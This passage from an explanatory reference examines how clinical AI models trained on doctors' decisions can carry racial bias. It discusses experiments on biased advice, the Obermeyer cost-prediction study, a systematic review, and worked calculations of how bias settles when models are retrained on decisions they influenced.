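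The table gives the odds ratios for calling the police, with 95% confidence intervals. A value above 1 means that participants were more likely to call the police for the first group named.

| Participants and comparison | No advice | Biased commands | Biased flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American against Caucasian | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) |
| Clinicians, Muslim against religion not mentioned | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |
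| Non-experts, African-American against Caucasian | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) |
| Non-experts, Muslim against religion not mentioned | 0.73 (0.53–1.01) | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |

Neither group of participants showed a significant bias without advice, but both did when given biased commands, and clinical training gave no clear protection. By this reference's own calculation, an odds ratio of 1.54 means that a clinician who would call the police for 50% of Caucasian men would call the police for 61% of African-American men in the same situations. Commands from the unbiased model produced no significant disparity.

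Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their original, unbiased judgement. For race, the data are too weak to support this conclusion. Among clinicians, the difference between 1.54 and 1.12 has a p-value of about 0.25, so it could easily be chance. The corresponding difference for religion is more convincing, with a p-value of about 0.03 (both p-values are this reference's own calculations). The best evidence for the effect of wording is how often people followed the model's advice. A command from the biased model to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.82, while a flag from the same model had no detectable effect.

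The researchers acknowledge that stating a man's race explicitly may have made participants wary of showing bias, so decisions made without advice may be biased in practice even though they weren't in the experiment. The biased model was also far more biased than the one in the nursing-note simulation. If a model's recommendation rates differ by only 3 percentage points by race, clinicians are unlikely to notice the bias, but it also changes few of their decisions.

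Showing clinicians why a model gave its advice may not protect patients from the model's bias. Jabbour and colleagues tested this safeguard in 2023 with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when the model highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on, and the difference between the two was not significant. e-HAIL's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the highlights showed the model using irrelevant details, such as low bone density in patients over 80. That bias concerned age, and bias would be harder to detect in a model that relied on thousands of ordinary words.

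In a smaller experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs. The AI's suggestions significantly shifted the doses, and adding a simple explanation made no further difference.

Clinicians don't follow advice blindly, however. In pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found clear cases of automation bias, in which people make an error they probably wouldn't have made without the AI, only about 7% of the time. Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 critical care physicians deliberately difficult sepsis cases, on which the AI's advice was often poor. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one 56.3% of the time, compared with the 31.8% they would have achieved by always following the recommendation.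 When the advice was poor, they often chose a neighbouring plan instead. Physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, not significantly different from 56.3%.

In that experiment, physicians did worse with the less commanding formats. They chose an optimal treatment 47.9% of the time when they saw several options to consider and 42.9% when they saw options to avoid, though only the second figure was significantly below 56.3%. This result and the crisis-hotline result seem to conflict because the experiments measured different things. An expert can notice and adjust a poor sepsis plan because it conflicts with details of the patient's case. A small racial gap shows up only across many patients, so a doctor who sees one patient at a time would not see an error to correct.

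Softening a good model's advice can also remove its benefits. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI support for decisions about life-saving treatment in emergencies. Information with recommendations improved decisions, but an AI summary of the information alone made no significant difference.

### A race-blind algorithm in real use

The best-known evidence from actual care concerns a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose which patients with complex illnesses would get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to the algorithm's inputs and scores and the patients' health records. The algorithm did not use race. It used insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year,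 on the assumption that patients with high costs were the ones who needed help.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment in the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

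The algorithm predicted costs accurately. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicted cost correctly would underestimate how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes for the lower costs, including barriers to getting care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

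The algorithm could learn this bias more easily than the model in the nursing-note simulation could, because that model could copy bias only by picking up clues to race. Here, the claims data recorded the lower level of care that Black patients had received. Patients with the same score went on to have similar costs regardless of race, so the algorithm must have captured most of the racial difference in spending. The one-third pass-through from the simulation would be far too low an estimate for a model like this.

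Doctors could have corrected for the algorithm's bias, because they received information about patients above the 55th percentile and could consider them for the programme. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, which is not significantly different. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%. Doctors' judgement therefore didn't undo the bias, though they may not be solely responsible, because administrative rules also affected enrolment.

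The study shows that a race-blind algorithm in real-world use directed help to White patients over sicker Black patients. It doesn't measure whether the patients who missed out got sicker as a result.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients after the researchers contacted it. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed the label from cost to a combination of health and cost, still without using race. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, and they planned to develop the fix for later versions. Obermeyer discussed how far the industry has come since the study in a June 2026 KFF podcast episode, *Is AI (Still) Biased?*

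### What studies of other algorithms have found

The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality commissioned a systematic review after members of Congress wrote to it in 2020 with concerns about race in clinical decisions. The review, published in March 2024, covers 63 studies. Of these, 51 were modelling studies, which calculate what an algorithm would have recommended, and only one was a randomised trial. Penn LDI, some of whose researchers worked on the review, reports that algorithms can either reduce or worsen racial disparities, whether or not they use race.

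In an earlier version of the review, *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, Tipton, Leas and Flores (2023) found 17 studies of how algorithms affect disparities, and the results varied with the type of study. Eleven studies found that algorithms perpetuated or worsened disparities, five that they reduced them, and one that they made no difference. The eleven unfavourable studies all either modelled an algorithm's effects or looked back at existing records. The three studies that compared care before and after an algorithm was introduced found that disparities fell or did not change.

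The largest improvement followed the introduction of a score for allocating donor lungs, which doesn't use race. Before it, 43.8% of Black patients and 30.8% of White patients died or became too ill for a transplant within three years of joining the waiting list. Afterwards, the figures were 14.0% and 13.3%. A revised system for allocating kidneys, which uses ethnicity, narrowed the gap in access to the waiting list. A scoring method for chest pain in emergency departments had no significant effect on racial differences in deaths and heart attacks among low-risk patients.

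These results are encouraging about algorithms in general, but they provide little evidence about models trained to copy doctors, because none of the three systems is such a model. Improvements found in before-and-after studies may also have causes other than the algorithm, and Tipton and colleagues rated two of the three studies as having a high risk of bias.

One of the modelling studies is closer to the nursing-note case because it tested a program that reads text. The program was meant to find patients who need help with opioid misuse, and it missed 32% of the Black patients who were misusing opioids, compared with 17% of the White patients. This could deprive Black patients of help, but a modelling study can't show how often staff would have found the missed patients anyway. Shazia Mehmood Siddique, the 2024 review's first author, told Penn LDI that racial disparities have so many causes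 that existing studies often can't attribute them to an algorithm.

### Comparing the model with the doctors it would advise

A hospital has to compare a model with its current doctors as well as with an ideal. Suppose clinicians treat 80% of eligible White patients and 70% of eligible Black patients, and a model trained on their decisions has mean scores of 76.7% and 73.3%, respectively. The model is unfair, because both groups need treatment equally. Yet if the hospital treated patients at those rates, the gap would shrink from 10 points to 3.3. Of every 1,000 eligible patients in each group, 33 more Black patients and 33 fewer White patients would get treatment, and a quarter of these patients overall would still go untreated (this reference's own arithmetic).

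In practice, however, hospitals set a threshold, and the same scores give a 50-point gap in recommendations at 0.75 but none at 0.50. The model can therefore be much fairer or much less fair than the doctors, depending on the threshold the hospital chooses.

The outcome also depends on how clinicians combine the model's advice with their own judgement. The table shows this reference's calculations of the treatment gap, in percentage points, when clinicians with a 10-point bias of their own use the model in four ways.

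| How clinicians use the advice | Advice has a 3.3-point gap | Advice has a 50-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 10 | 10 |
| Give it a weight of 30% and their own judgement 70% | 8 | 22 |
| Follow it exactly | 3.3 | 50 |
| Start from the advice and add their own bias | 13.3 | 60 |

The last row is the worrying one because even advice that is fairer than the doctors' own decisions makes treatment less equal. This would happen if, for example, doctors accepted the model's estimate of how likely a patient was to need the drug but still doubted Black patients' reports of pain.

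A little evidence supports this pattern. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, played from the same script by either a White man or a Black woman. The physicians answered four questions, received advice from GPT-4, and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the White man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. The gap was 16 points before the advice and 15 after, so the advice did not widen the disparity but barely reduced it.

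In this case, the disparity favoured the Black patient. The researchers couldn't determine why, but they suggest that physicians may have behaved differently because someone was watching. With only one patient case and 25 physicians in each group, the trial is weak evidence about how clinicians' own biases combine with advice. It also didn't test biased advice. The crisis-hotline experiment did, but its participants showed no bias of their own. Neither experiment tested what happens when biased doctors use a model that is less biased than they are, which a hospital would need to know.

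A model's racial gap may also be much closer to the doctors' gap than it was in the simulation. Licoppe and colleagues' race-blind admission model reproduced nearly all of the gap in the real decisions it was trained on, though differences in medical need probably explain much of that gap.

### When a model learns from decisions it has influenced

Hospitals may retrain a model on new records, which then include decisions the model influenced. Suppose clinicians always add 10 points of bias to the gap in the model's advice, and each new model reproduces one third of the gap in its training data. The first model learns from a 10-point gap. Over the next rounds, the gaps grow as follows (this reference's own arithmetic).

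| Model | Gap in the training data | Gap in the advice | Gap in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10.0 | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| Second | 13.3 | 4.4 | 14.4 |
| Third | 14.4 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| After many rounds | 15.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |

The treatment gap settles at 15 points because the model passes on one third of it, or 5 points, and clinicians add 10. The model's advice would be fairer than the doctors' decisions, but patients would be left with a gap 50% wider than before. In general, if clinicians add *b* points and the pass-through is *k*, the gap settles at *b* / (1 − *k*).

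Redaction still helps in this example. If the model could see race and passed on the whole gap, each round would add another 10 points until one group's treatment rate reached 0% or 100%. With a pass-through of 0.65, which corresponds to an AUC for race of 0.95, the gap would settle at about 29 points. With a pass-through of 0.24, which the formula gives for the New York notes, it would settle at about 13 points (this reference's own arithmetic).

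The result reverses if clinicians average the advice with their own judgement. If they give the model a weight of 30% and the pass-through is one third, the gap settles at about 7.8 points by this reference's own arithmetic, below the original 10. Retraining therefore doesn't always amplify bias, and a hospital can't predict whether it will without knowing how its clinicians use the advice.

Both calculations assume that clinicians' own bias stays the same. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* raises the concern that people may perpetuate systematic errors from AI advice. If clinicians came to share the model's bias, the gap could settle at a higher level. A hospital could monitor this by having some clinicians work without the model and comparing their decisions over time.

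### Whether less treatment is worse

In the nursing-note simulation, every eligible patient is supposed to get the treatment, so missing it counts as harm by definition. This assumption is reasonable for some real treatments, such as statins, which lower the risk of heart attacks and strokes in patients with diseased arteries. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* describes a study of 808 women eligible for statins. In that study, Black women had about half the odds of reporting that they took one (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.78). Some of these women may have declined a statin or stopped taking it, but a model that learned to recommend statins less often to Black women would probably harm their health.

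A racial gap in opioid prescribing can harm the patients who get fewer opioids or those who get more, depending on the condition being treated. Opioids relieve severe pain, but they can also lead to addiction and fatal overdoses. A doctor who refuses morphine to a Black patient with a broken thigh bone leaves that patient in needless pain. If the same doctor prescribes opioids for a mild back strain to White patients but not to Black patients, the White patients may be the ones harmed. Both decisions are discriminatory, and a model could learn both from the same records.

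Closing an opioid gap by raising the lower prescribing rate could therefore hurt some of the patients meant to benefit. An experimenter could study this by simulating some patients whom the drug harms more than it helps, and biased doctors who overtreat White patients as well as undertreat Black ones.

### What a stronger study would need

To study harm in real care, researchers would have to measure patients' need for treatment without depending on the treating clinicians. In an emergency department, research staff could ask every patient about their pain and whether they wanted an opioid, and record any medical reason to avoid one. Routine pain scores could miss the patients of most interest, since ambulance crews, for example, record them less often for minority patients. The study should also include several hospitals, because the clues to race and the doctors' biases may differ between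 them.

The researchers could begin with a silent trial, in which the model runs on current patients but nobody treating them sees its output, so it can't affect their care. For each race, they would compare the share of patients who needed the drug, the share whom clinicians treated, and the share for whom the model recommended treatment. They could then tell whether the racial gap was wider in the model's recommendations or in the clinicians' decisions, and which threshold would leave the fewest patients in pain. They couldn't tell whether clinicians would follow the model's recommendations.

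For that, the researchers would have to show the model's advice to randomly selected clinicians. Each clinician could record a plan before seeing the advice, as the physicians did in the chest-pain trial, so that the researchers could tell whether clinicians averaged it with their own view or added their bias to it. The outcomes should include pain an hour after treatment, return visits, and opioid use some months later.

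Such a trial would have to be large. If clinicians gave the advice a weight of 30%, the treatment gap would fall from 10 points to 8. The trial would need about 58,000 eligible patients, half Black and half White, to have an 80% chance of detecting that change, even if every treatment decision were independent. If clinicians followed the model exactly and the gap fell to 3.3 points, about 5,300 would be enough (this reference's own arithmetic). Detecting an effect on health would probably require more patients. With a weight of 30%, the advice would raise Black patients' treatment rate by only 1 point and lower White patients' rate by the same amount, so any change in average pain or later opioid use would be very small.
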